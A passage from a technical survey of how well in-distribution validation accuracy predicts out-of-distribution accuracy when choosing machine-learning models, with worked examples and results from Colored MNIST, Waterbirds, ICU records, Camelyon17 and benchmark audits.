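A higher a raises both accuracies. If w and a vary independently around averages w̄ and ā, with standard deviations σ_w and σ_a, the covariance between ID and OOD accuracy is approximately

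(1 − w̄)² σ_a² − (85 − ā)(ā − 10) σ_w².

The first term comes from differences in skill, which move the two accuracies in the same direction, and the second comes from differences in the use of colour, which move them in opposite directions. For a pool with w̄ = 0.5 and ā = 70, the covariance is 0.25σ_a² − 900σ_w², which is positive only if σ_a is more than 60 times σ_w.

| Main difference between the models | σ_w | σ_a | Correlation | Expected regret, 20 candidates |
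|---|---|---|---|---|
| use of colour | 0.20 | 2 points | −0.92 | 43 points |
| both | 0.10 | 6 points | 0 | 13 points |
| skill at reading shape | 0.02 | 6 points | 0.89 | 0.7 points |

All three pools face the same shift. A team that included many half-trained networks could see out-of-distribution accuracy rise with validation accuracy across its whole pool, then find that the relationship reverses among its well-trained candidates.

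In the Colored MNIST experiment by Ye, Xie and colleagues, reliance on colour seems to have been the main factor. Their plot shows OOD accuracy falling as validation accuracy rises, though they give no coefficient. OOD accuracy also fell as the networks' features varied more between the training domains. Their combined selection rule penalises this variation, so the rule would disfavour networks that rely on colour.

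### Validating on rebalanced images

The minority of training images in which colour and label disagree can be used to correct the ranking. On a validation set in which half the images of each colour have each label, following colour gives 50%. A model that otherwise reads shape perfectly then scores

50w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 25w,

which falls with w, as OOD accuracy does.

Li and colleagues build such a set without colour labels. They train a network to predict which domain an image came from, given the image and its label. Since the two training domains differ only in how colour relates to the label, the network has to use colour. For each validation image, they then find the image with the other label whose features in this network are most similar, and add it to the set. The table shows accuracy on the reversed domain when only the validation set changes. The VREx method penalises differences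 in loss between training domains.

| Training method | Ordinary validation set | Rebalanced validation set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 30.7 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 33.2 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 40.1 |
| VREx | 10.2 | 49.9 |

ERM's 30.7 is close to the 30.0 that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got from ERM with oracle selection, so selecting on the rebalanced set probably picked nearly the best network that ERM had produced. For IRM, the result was still well below the oracle's 65.2. When Li and colleagues also balanced the training batches, ERM reached 69.7. Bad selection therefore explains only about a third of ERM's shortfall on this domain, and the rest is due to the lack of good candidates in the pool.

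Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, select models without using validation accuracy. They train a network with two sets of features, one meant to hold stable information and the other domain-specific information. They then choose the candidate whose two sets are closest to independent, given the label, on held-out training-domain data. Their two variants scored 50.6 and 53.0 on the reversed domain, close to the 50 expected from guessing, while six other methods scored about 10 under validation selection. On the other two domains, TCRI scored only 55 to 60, compared with 72 to 73 for ERM. Because the comparison changes the training method along with the selection rule, it can't show how much the rule contributed.

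### Added correlations in patient records

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients, predicting which would die in hospital. They trained on hospitals in three US regions and tested on a fourth, the South. This shift alone did not hurt performance. ERM had an AUC of 0.879 in the South, no worse than a model trained there. They then added misleading features.

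One artificial signal was a copy of the label with errors. The copy was wrong for an average of 50% of training patients in the mildest setting and 10% in the most extreme. In the South, it was wrong for 90% of patients in every setting. Another signal was noise added to the patient's admission weight. This noise increased with the label in the training regions and decreased with it in the South.

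For each training method, they searched ten hyperparameter settings, repeated the search five times, and selected the best model in two ways. One used pooled validation data from the training regions. The other used data from a separate group of hospitals, halfway between the training and target data, where the added feature carried no information about the label.

| Added feature | ERM's AUC in the South, selected on training regions | Selected on the intermediate hospitals |
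|---|---|---|
| none | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| label copy, 50% wrong in training | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| label copy, 30% wrong | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| label copy, 10% wrong | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| noise on weight, weaker link to the label | 0.388 | 0.446 |
| noise on weight, stronger link | 0.209 | 0.492 |

An AUC of 0.305 is much worse than guessing (0.5). With the 10% label copy, switching the validation data to the intermediate hospitals raised the AUC of all eight training methods, from 0.31–0.40 to 0.61–0.73. The choice of validation data affected AUC far more than the choice of method.

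In the row with 30% errors, the AUC is well below 0.87 under both rules, and the intermediate hospitals barely helped. Probably none of the ten candidates ignored the added feature, in which case no selection rule could have done much better.

Zhang and colleagues say the advantage of the intermediate hospitals was to be expected, because they designed these hospitals to lie between the training and target data. A real team would rarely know that about a hospital. They also dropped some patients to make the death rate depend on sex, with the pattern reversed in the South. In that test, selecting on the intermediate hospitals, where both sexes had the same death rate, raised ERM's AUC only from 0.766 to 0.778. In a similar test on chest X-rays, selecting on the intermediate domain was slightly worse (0.624 against 0.640).

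### Waterbirds

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. According to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), the two training groups whose background matches the bird type have 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched groups have 184 and 56. Background therefore matches bird type in 95% of the training images.

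Unlike Colored MNIST, Waterbirds has no deliberate label noise, so a perfect bird recogniser would come first on any test. Real networks make mistakes, however, and ID accuracy gives 19 times as much weight to mistakes on matching images as to mistakes on mismatched ones. Suppose network A is right on 97% of matching and 60% of mismatched images, and network B on 95% and 85%. On data with the training proportions their accuracies are

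A: 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 60 = 95.2

B: 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 85 = 94.5.

Validation selection picks A, which is 25 points worse on the mismatched birds.

Teney and colleagues trained classifiers on this dataset with ten random seeds and plotted ID and worst-group accuracy at every epoch (one pass through the training data). They did this for fully fine-tuned ResNet-50s and for linear classifiers on frozen ResNet-50 features. Both plots show an inverse trend, and the epochs with the best ID accuracy are not those with the best worst-group accuracy. Among the linear classifiers, ID accuracy varies by about 10 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 30. Some of these models come from methods that deliberately balance the groups, so the models differ widely in how much they rely on the background. As with colour, that makes an inverse trend more likely. A pool of plain ERM runs might show a weaker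 one.

### Selecting by worst-group accuracy

If every validation image has a group label, a team can calculate accuracy separately for each group and choose the model whose lowest group accuracy is highest. B clearly wins by this measure in the example above. The validation images are the same, but the matching groups no longer outweigh the mismatched ones.

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this matters on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of about 163,000 training images show blond men. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" tend to indicate a contradiction. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and its groups depend on whether the comment mentions, for example, a religion. For each of seven training methods, the researchers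 tried 50 hyperparameter settings, ran each five times, and used validation data to choose both the setting and the epoch. The table gives test worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, for five of the methods.

| Training method | Selected by worst-group validation accuracy | Selected by average validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice (retrains with extra copies of images an early model got wrong) | 74.1 | 54.4 |
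| class reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| group subsampling (cuts every group to the size of the smallest) | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| group DRO (minimises the loss of the worst group) | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Across all seven methods, selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points. The best method beat ERM by only 7.0 points when both used worst-group selection. ERM with worst-group selection beat group DRO with average selection by 7.9 points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels are most critical for model selection and less so for training. A team that can label groups for only a few thousand images should therefore probably label its validation set first.

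Group subsampling lost the least, probably because the background no longer predicts the label in its training data. Its candidates then differ less in how much they rely on the background, so selecting among them by average accuracy does less harm.

Published comparisons tend to assume that group labels are available for choosing checkpoints. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy for every method, even those that use no group labels in training. This makes the comparison fair, but a team without group labels should expect lower scores than those reported.

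*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tests average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy as selection rules, and uses worst-class accuracy where group labels are missing. Worst-class accuracy needs only class labels, but it would help little with model selection on a Waterbirds validation set with the training proportions. Images with mismatched backgrounds make up 5% of each class, so a model that used only the background would score 95% on both classes and 0% on its worst group.

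### Small groups and missing groups

Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it depends on the smallest groups. With 56 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.3 points. That is precise enough to tell A from B, but not to rank candidates a few points apart.

*ShakyPrepend* (2026) studies algorithms meant to predict well for many overlapping groups, and shows how sample size affects hyperparameter selection. With 26,000 training points per run, choosing hyperparameters by worst-group loss improved worst-group performance. With 260, this method was unreliable, and for one algorithm it could lead to a larger worst-group loss than choosing by total loss. The paper recommends tuning for the measure that matters when validation data are plentiful, but says total loss is often more reliable when they are scarce.

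*SpurCon* (2026), which deals with misleading cues in medical images, trains each configuration with several seeds to reduce the noise. It first compares configurations by mean worst-group accuracy, then picks the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation. This guards against a lucky seed, but it wouldn't help much if the few validation images in the smallest group were unusual, because the models from every seed are evaluated on the same images.

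Averaging doesn't help if a group is missing. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out that in extreme cases the training data contain no examples of some groups. If every water bird in the validation set were on water and every land bird on land, a model that recognised birds and one that recognised backgrounds could both score 100%. Neither group labels nor rebalancing would help, because the set would contain no water birds on land or land birds on water, the groups that would separate the two models.

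Ye, Xie and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate an unlearnable problem. In all the available domains, images labelled 0 have a red background and images labelled 1 have a blue one. In other domains, the colours are swapped. Without other knowledge, a learner can't tell from the training data whether the task is to classify digits or colours.

The missing information has to come from outside the in-distribution data, but a small sample may be enough. With 50 photographs of mismatched birds and an accuracy around 75%, the standard error is about 6 points, so a 25-point difference like the one between A and B would usually show up. Hospital data can come close to the extreme case. In the most skewed cohorts that Zech and colleagues built, one hospital had a pneumonia rate of 0.1% among 10,000 patients, or about ten cases. A validation set with a fifth of the patients would contain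 about two of those cases.

### Are these reversals only an artefact?

An obvious objection is that researchers created these reversals themselves, and Zhang and colleagues raise it about their own experiments. The correlations they added are simple and extreme, and often involve a single variable that the model should avoid. They expect real correlations to be subtler and harder to isolate. They also warn that good results on Colored MNIST seem to have little to do with results on real data. Their results partly support the objection. Without added correlations, selecting models on the intermediate domain was no better than selecting them on the training domains, either for the patient records or for pneumonia on chest X-rays (0.697 against 0.718).

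Li and colleagues reply that a change in correlation can occur in real photographs as easily as in synthetic images. They think researchers overlook it because benchmark data are usually shuffled, which hides biases in how the data were collected. In one of their tests, the task is to recognise beards in CelebA photographs, and wearing a hat is the misleading feature. ERM scored 16.8% on the reversed domain with the ordinary validation set and 37.4% with a rebalanced one. Because Li and colleagues set the strength of the correlation themselves, the test shows that a reversal can occur in real photographs but doesn't show that this is common.

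The objection applies more to the size of these effects than to their direction. A drop from 85% to 10% in a feature's reliability is probably rare outside a laboratory, and so is a regret of 65 points. But the ranking reverses under a much weaker condition, when a feature that is more reliable than the real signal in training becomes somewhat less reliable than that signal in the target. Teney and colleagues argue that such reversals happen in practice, and report inverse trends in data that was not built to produce them.

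## Camelyon17: equal validation accuracy, different results at a new hospital

Validation accuracy can be almost useless for choosing a model on Camelyon17, even though nobody added a misleading feature to the dataset. It consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to tell whether a small square of tissue contains tumour. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut 50 slides, ten from each hospital, into about 456,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch is labelled as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Half the patches in each part of the dataset have this label, so guessing scores 50%.

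| Part | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 |
| ID validation | the same 30 slides | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| OOD test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 |

The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, which changes its colour. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital as the target because its patches look the most distinctive.

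Because the classes are balanced within each hospital, a network can't gain accuracy by recognising the hospital, although it could in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. The classes aren't balanced within each slide, however, because slides with large tumours contribute more tumour patches. A network that recognises a slide by its colour can therefore probably gain some accuracy on the ID validation set, which comes from the same slides. Neighbouring patches also start only 32 pixels apart and share two-thirds of their pixels, so a validation patch can largely repeat a training patch. The first version of iWildCam had a similar problem with bursts of near-identical photographs.

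*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses patches from two of the hospitals, and in this selection colouring does correlate with tumour. It warns that a test set from the same source could easily fail to reveal a network's reliance on colour.

### Ten runs of one recipe

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, ten times from scratch with different seeds and with hyperparameters tuned on the in-distribution validation set. Accuracy averaged 98.7% in distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 65.8% at the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

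The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, if accuracies are normally distributed. If the tiny differences in ID accuracy say nothing about the new hospital, the expected regret is therefore

1.54 × 4.9 = 7.5 points.

Even the 0.1-point spread in ID accuracy may be partly noise, since the standard error of a single score is about 0.06 points. Koh and colleagues describe a subtle failure in which some combinations of seed and hyperparameters do well at both the old and new hospitals, but "we cannot reliably choose these models" from the training and validation data.

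To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set. Average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the drop at that hospital is probably due to the distribution shift.

The gap also appears in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), which follows nearly the same procedure and uses ID data to select a checkpoint. That checkpoint scored 96.6% on ID validation but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

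Results on this dataset are not always this poor. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues used a different set-up and selected models on OOD validation data. ERM reached 94.7%, and 15 of the 16 training methods scored between 93.5% and 95.5%, so the choice between those 15 hardly mattered. Ye and colleagues also found that diversity shift dominates in Camelyon17, so validation accuracy can be a poor guide even when a shift doesn't reverse an obvious correlation.

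### From 50% to 95% at the same ID accuracy

Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on Camelyon17. Among those with 95% in-distribution (ID) accuracy, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. If the models were spread evenly over that range, choosing among them by ID accuracy would give an OOD accuracy 22.5 points below the best model's, on average.

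Random variation between training runs is an obvious possible explanation, so Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the accuracies, but R² stayed almost the same. They also tried stopping training early, pretraining on ImageNet, and colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals.

| Models | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
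|---|---|---|
| trained from scratch to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | not given | 0.77 |
| stopped at the best accuracy at the fourth hospital | not given | 0.46 |
| pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| trained with colour jitter | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The first row means that some kinds of model consistently do better at the new hospital than their ID accuracy suggests, and others consistently do worse. Colour jitter raised OOD accuracy considerably and made it much more predictable, so differences in how much the models rely on colour probably cause a large part of the scatter. With jitter, averaging removed most of the remaining scatter, but a team that deploys a single network would still face that run-to-run variation. All the models trained with jitter had fairly high ID accuracy, so the close fit might not extend to weaker models.

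The second row is the most encouraging for selecting models by validation accuracy, because a team doing so would normally stop each run at its best ID validation accuracy. Miller and colleagues don't know why stopping there raised R² so much. Even an R² of 0.77 leaves a lot of room for error in ranking models with nearly equal ID accuracy, and it was calculated from averages of ten runs.

### Near-duplicate patches

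Miller and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The OOD test set has only ten slides, and patches from one slide show the same tissue with the same stain. A network that misclassifies one patch will probably misclassify many others like it, so the 85,054 patches contain much less information than the same number of independent images.

A standard formula from survey sampling gives an idea of how much less. If each slide contributes m patches, and the errors on two patches from the same slide have a correlation of ρ, then n patches are worth about

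n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 8,505 patches per slide and a ρ of only 0.05, the whole test set is worth about 200 independent patches. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.8 points instead of 0.14.

To test the idea, Miller and colleagues used a simplified version of CIFAR-10 with only airplanes and cats. They took k images of each class from both CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version, CIFAR-10.2, and made altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. They then compared the models' accuracies on the two sets. The linear fit was very poor with one or two original images per class. With 100 or 500 it was much better, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94.

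Near-duplicates in the training set weakened the trend far less than those in the test set. R² was still 0.89 when the models trained on copies of just two images per class. Having few distinct test images can therefore weaken a trend even under a shift that normally gives a nearly perfect line.

This experiment shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't establish that it is correct for Camelyon17. Repetition could easily change the order of models whose accuracies differ by a few points. It less convincingly explains a range from 50% to 95%, because a model that does no better than guessing on all ten slides has very probably failed at that hospital. Colour jitter also improved the fit without changing the test slides. More slides from the fifth hospital would make its accuracies more precise, but those accuracies would probably still not closely follow validation accuracy.

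### A validation set from another hospital

Because the goal is high OOD accuracy, WILDS provides validation data from a fourth hospital, which is new to the model and poses a problem similar to the one it will face at the fifth. Koh and colleagues also call evaluation on data from a separate hospital the gold standard for medical models, although many studies lack the data to do it.

Tuning the hyperparameters on the fourth hospital instead of the ID validation set raised average accuracy at the fifth from 65.8% to 70.3%, while ID accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.2%. Each average is over ten runs, and the 4.5-point gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is likely but not certain to be real. On the five other WILDS datasets in the same comparison, the gains ranged from 0 to 1.2 points.

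This seems to contradict DomainBed, where selecting models by in-distribution validation accuracy worked better than holding out whole domains. Koh and colleagues suggest the results differ because WILDS datasets tend to have more domains, and because the domains in DomainBed can differ more from one another. The first reason can't apply to Camelyon17, which has only five hospitals. Also, holding out a domain in DomainBed leaves less data for training, while the extra validation data in Camelyon17, like that in the study by Wenzel and colleagues, did not reduce the training set.

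The fourth hospital was no help in choosing a training method:

| Training method | ID validation | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

CORAL has the highest ID accuracy and ties for first at the fourth hospital, but it is 10.8 points less accurate than ERM at the fifth. The methods' order at the fourth hospital is almost exactly the reverse of their order at the fifth. Scores at the fourth hospital are within 1.3 points of each other, so the order there is partly due to chance, but ERM's lead over CORAL at the fifth is more than three times its standard error.

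Accuracy at the fourth hospital also poorly predicted which ERM run would do best at the fifth. Runs that differed only in random seed varied far more in accuracy at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, partly because Koh and colleagues had stopped each run when its accuracy at the fourth was highest. They conclude that even testing at one separate hospital may not be enough.

### Rising, then falling

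So far, equal ID accuracy has gone with very different OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that Camelyon17 also contains an inverse trend. They started with the ten DenseNets that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds. In each one they froze everything except the last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into a prediction. They then retrained that layer from random starting weights with ten seeds and recorded the result after each of 1 to 10 epochs, which gives

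10 networks × 10 seeds × 10 training lengths = 1,000 ERM classifiers.

Within one DenseNet, changing the last layer's seed had little effect, but changing the training length mattered more. In nearly all the networks, ID accuracy and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions across the epochs. The effect is small. Close-up plots for the fourth hospital cover only about two points of ID accuracy and two points of OOD accuracy, so choosing the wrong epoch could lower OOD accuracy there by at most about two points.

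To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues repeated the retraining with 24 classifiers at a time and a loss that rewards them for being different:

classification loss + λ Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

Here h is the frozen features of training image x, gᵢ is one of the 24 classifiers, and ∇gᵢ(h) is the gradient of its winning class's score with respect to the features. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the list of weights for the winning class. The product is therefore large when two classifiers give weight to the same features. The penalty pushes them to use different features, while the classification loss still trains them to classify correctly.

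These 24,000 classifiers extend the pattern. For several of the networks, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy to a peak and then falls, so selecting by validation accuracy would choose a classifier past the peak. The pattern is less clear for other networks, partly because even this method produces no classifiers in large parts of the range.

Teney and colleagues attribute the fall to spurious features, and prove for linear regression that adding such a feature can lower the ID loss while raising the OOD loss. A small version of their set-up also produces the peak. Suppose y = x + e, where x is a reliable feature and e is random noise with variance 1. A second feature, s, equals y plus its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data and 2 in the target data. Now take models that predict x + k(s − x), where k is how much they rely on s. Their mean squared errors are

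ID error = (1 − k)² + 0.25k²

OOD error = (1 − k)² + 4k².

| Reliance on s (k) | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

A little reliance on s helps on both distributions, because s still carries some information in the target data. Beyond k = 0.2, relying more on s improves performance on ID data but worsens it on the target. Unlike colour in Colored MNIST, s keeps the same direction of correlation with y and only becomes noisier, which could plausibly happen to a colour cue when a hospital stains its tissue differently.

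### How a pool of models can hide the fall

Wenzel and colleagues saw only a vertical line on Camelyon17. To show how a biased selection of models could have hidden the falling trend, Teney and colleagues plotted only their ERM classifiers trained for 10 epochs, with those from all ten DenseNets together. The plot showed a vertical line instead of the falling trends.

Six invented classifiers on top of two networks show how this works:

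| Network | Epochs | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 97.0 | 72 |
| A | 5 | 97.4 | 71 |
| A | 10 | 97.8 | 70 |
| B | 1 | 97.0 | 82 |
| B | 5 | 97.4 | 81 |
| B | 10 | 97.8 | 80 |

Within each network, ID accuracy ranks the three classifiers in the reverse order of their OOD accuracy. Across all six classifiers, the correlation is only −0.16, because the ten-point difference between the networks is much larger than the two-point decline within each. The two 10-epoch classifiers both have 97.8% ID accuracy, so a plot of only those two is a vertical line.

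In this example, validation selection would end in a tie between the two 10-epoch classifiers, with an expected regret of 7 points. Of these, 5 come from not knowing which network is better and 2 from training too long. A random pick from all six classifiers would have an expected regret of 6 points. The hidden inverse trend therefore makes validation selection slightly worse than chance, but most of the regret comes from the vertical spread that Wenzel and colleagues had already described. Most of the regret for the real ERM classifiers probably has the same source, since their accuracy at the fifth hospital varies little within a network but greatly between networks.

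The demonstration shows that pooling can hide a falling trend, but not that it did so in the earlier study. Wenzel and colleagues trained for either 10 or 100 passes through the data. Both lengths might lie beyond the peak, but finding out would require checking the intermediate checkpoints. A 2025 analysis of subsets of Camelyon17 also examined trends that pooling hides.

Teney and colleagues also criticize, more broadly, studies that select models by validation accuracy before looking for a trend. These studies discard every model with less than the best ID accuracy, including any with slightly lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. They cite the Spawrious benchmark, whose creators tuned all methods for ID performance and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD results. Every method had an ID accuracy of 98–99%, which left hardly any variation for OOD accuracy to correlate with.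 Low regret in such a study may likewise mean only that the models with better OOD accuracy were discarded before the comparison.

### Paper abstracts and four other datasets

The Camelyon17 experiment is open to two objections. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer, and the clearest trends come from classifiers they deliberately made different. They also chose the number of classifiers and λ to produce a wide range of ID accuracies, so many of the candidates would not appear in an ordinary search.

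Teney and colleagues' experiment on paper abstracts avoids both problems. The task is to assign abstracts from the arXiv preprint server to one of 172 subject categories, with ID and OOD data from different periods. They fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a small pretrained language model, without the diversity loss. They used ordinary ERM and well-known alternatives such as balancing the classes, training on blends of two examples (mixup), and adjusting for changes in how common each class is. They ran each method with ten seeds and measured ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch.

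ID and OOD accuracy both varied widely, with a clear trade-off between them. The trade-off appeared across epochs and seeds of a single method as well as between methods, so ID accuracy was a poor guide both to when to stop training and to which method to use. One likely reason is that some subjects become more or less popular over time. Learning how common each category was in the training period raises a model's ID accuracy but lowers its accuracy in another period.

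Teney and colleagues count inverse trends on four of the five datasets they tested besides Camelyon17, though the preprint of the study adds that they occur "to different extent":

| Dataset | Target | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | another period | clear inverse trend |
| Waterbirds | worst group | clear inverse trend |
| CivilComments | worst group | noticeable trade-off with full fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
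| Yearbook portraits | another period | mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
| Hospital readmissions | another period | mostly rising |

Only two of the four are clear cases, and one of those is Waterbirds, which its creators designed to have misleading backgrounds. On the yearbook portraits, selecting by validation accuracy would still reject most of the bad models and lose a little accuracy among the best. For hospital readmissions, selecting by OOD performance would have helped only marginally. The CivilComments result suggests that retraining only the last layer doesn't create inverse trends by itself, since the trade-off there was larger when the whole network was trained.

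Teney and colleagues set out to find inverse trends, so four out of five isn't an estimate of how common they are. They say the frequency is difficult to estimate. The trade-off on Camelyon17 applies to classifiers built on these particular DenseNet features, not to the task in general, and a team with better features might not face it. The best published methods, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in the experiment. A team can't tell in advance which pattern its data will follow, so Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions instead of relying on ID accuracy alone.

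## Benchmarks re-examined in 2025: rising trends that hide falling ones

Teney and colleagues showed that plotting several networks together can hide a falling trend. Two papers from 2025 look for hidden trends in the target data instead. One argues that the target sets of most popular benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift under which relying on spurious features would lower a model's accuracy. The other finds that OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy over a whole target set while falling on a large part of it.

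### When a shift exposes a shortcut

Researchers often use domain generalization benchmarks to test whether models rely on spurious features. Such reliance should lower OOD accuracy, yet on many of these benchmarks OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that these benchmarks are misspecified because their shifts don't change the spurious correlations in ways that hurt models relying on them. A model can therefore use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the target.

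Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a network could learn to rely on the tube. A target set of untreated patients would reveal this problem, but one from a hospital that also X-rays mostly treated patients would not, because the tube remains a good cue there.

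Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), states one such condition in words. The link between the label and the features that don't cause it must either reverse in the target data or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there.

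A small invented example shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Let the label y be 1 or −1. A reliable feature c equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, in both training and target data. A spurious feature s also equals y plus noise of 1 in training, but in the target it equals m·y plus noise with a standard deviation of t. All the noise is normal and independent. A classifier predicts the sign of c + k·s, where k is its reliance on s. Its accuracies are

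ID accuracy = Φ( (1 + k) / √(1 + k²) )

OOD accuracy = Φ( (1 + km) / √(1 + k²t²) ).

ID accuracy is highest at k = 1. That classifier does worse on the target than one that ignores s (k = 0) if

(1 + m) / √(1 + t²) < 1.

A reversed link (m below 0) always meets this condition. If the link keeps its direction and the noise stays at 1, m has to fall below 0.41. If m stays at 1, the noise has to rise above 1.73.

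| Reliance on s (k) | ID accuracy | Target, link slightly weaker (m = 0.8) | Target, twice the noise (t = 2) | Target, link reversed (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 81.4 | 50.0 |

With the slightly weaker link, the three classifiers rank in the same order on both distributions, so the benchmark looks like another case of accuracy on the line. If the link is reversed, they rank in the opposite order on the target. Doubling the noise is enough to make the best ID classifier the worst of the three on the target.

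### The audit

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. By their criterion, those datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark with deliberately misleading backgrounds, made a similar complaint, pointing out that FMoW's test images come from later years but don't reverse the correlations in its training images. FMoW is also one of the datasets on which Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect line.

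*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations for six targets from DomainBed and WILDS and for one set of chest X-rays. The Pearson coefficients are for probit-transformed accuracies.

| Dataset and target | Models | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital A | 944 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
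| CivilComments, other identity groups | 710 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 4,200 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| TerraIncognita, location 46 | 2,980 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 1,800 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Camelyon17, hospital B | 944 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

All seven Pearson coefficients are high, but several Spearman coefficients are much lower. The pools range from AlexNet (2012) to recent vision transformers and include networks trained from scratch. The weakest models may have inflated the Pearson coefficients. On VLCS and TerraIncognita, ID accuracy therefore ranks the models only moderately well, even though the pools show "accuracy on the line".

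The two Camelyon17 results contrast with the wide scatter that Miller and colleagues found. Judging by the number of patches, hospitals A and B are two of the three that WILDS uses for training, whereas the usual target is the fifth hospital. The same dataset can apparently pass or fail the audit depending on which hospital is the target.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the pool. In the Colored MNIST arithmetic, a pool of models that differed mainly in skill had a correlation of 0.89 even though the link between colour and label was fully reversed. So a rising line doesn't prove that a shift is harmless unless the pool also contains models that rely on the spurious feature to different degrees.

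A benchmark can lack a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy without being a good test of spurious correlations. A target set with few distinct images can obscure the trend, as the CIFAR-10 experiment with near-duplicates showed. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative. Larger training sets didn't fix this and sometimes made it worse.

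Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for new benchmarks in natural interventions, which are outside events, such as a pandemic, that change the data. They also catalogue the few datasets that meet their conditions. According to Stanford HAI, they advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not to average results over datasets. They also recommend considering other selection criteria when the evaluation data don't reflect the intended deployment.

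This is good advice for testing a method meant to ignore spurious features, but less clearly right for a team that has to choose a model. If the team's target data differ from its training data in the same mild way as in a "misspecified" benchmark, the rising trend on that benchmark is useful evidence that choosing by validation accuracy will work. However, the team rarely knows how its target data differ.

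### Searching a target set for a falling trend

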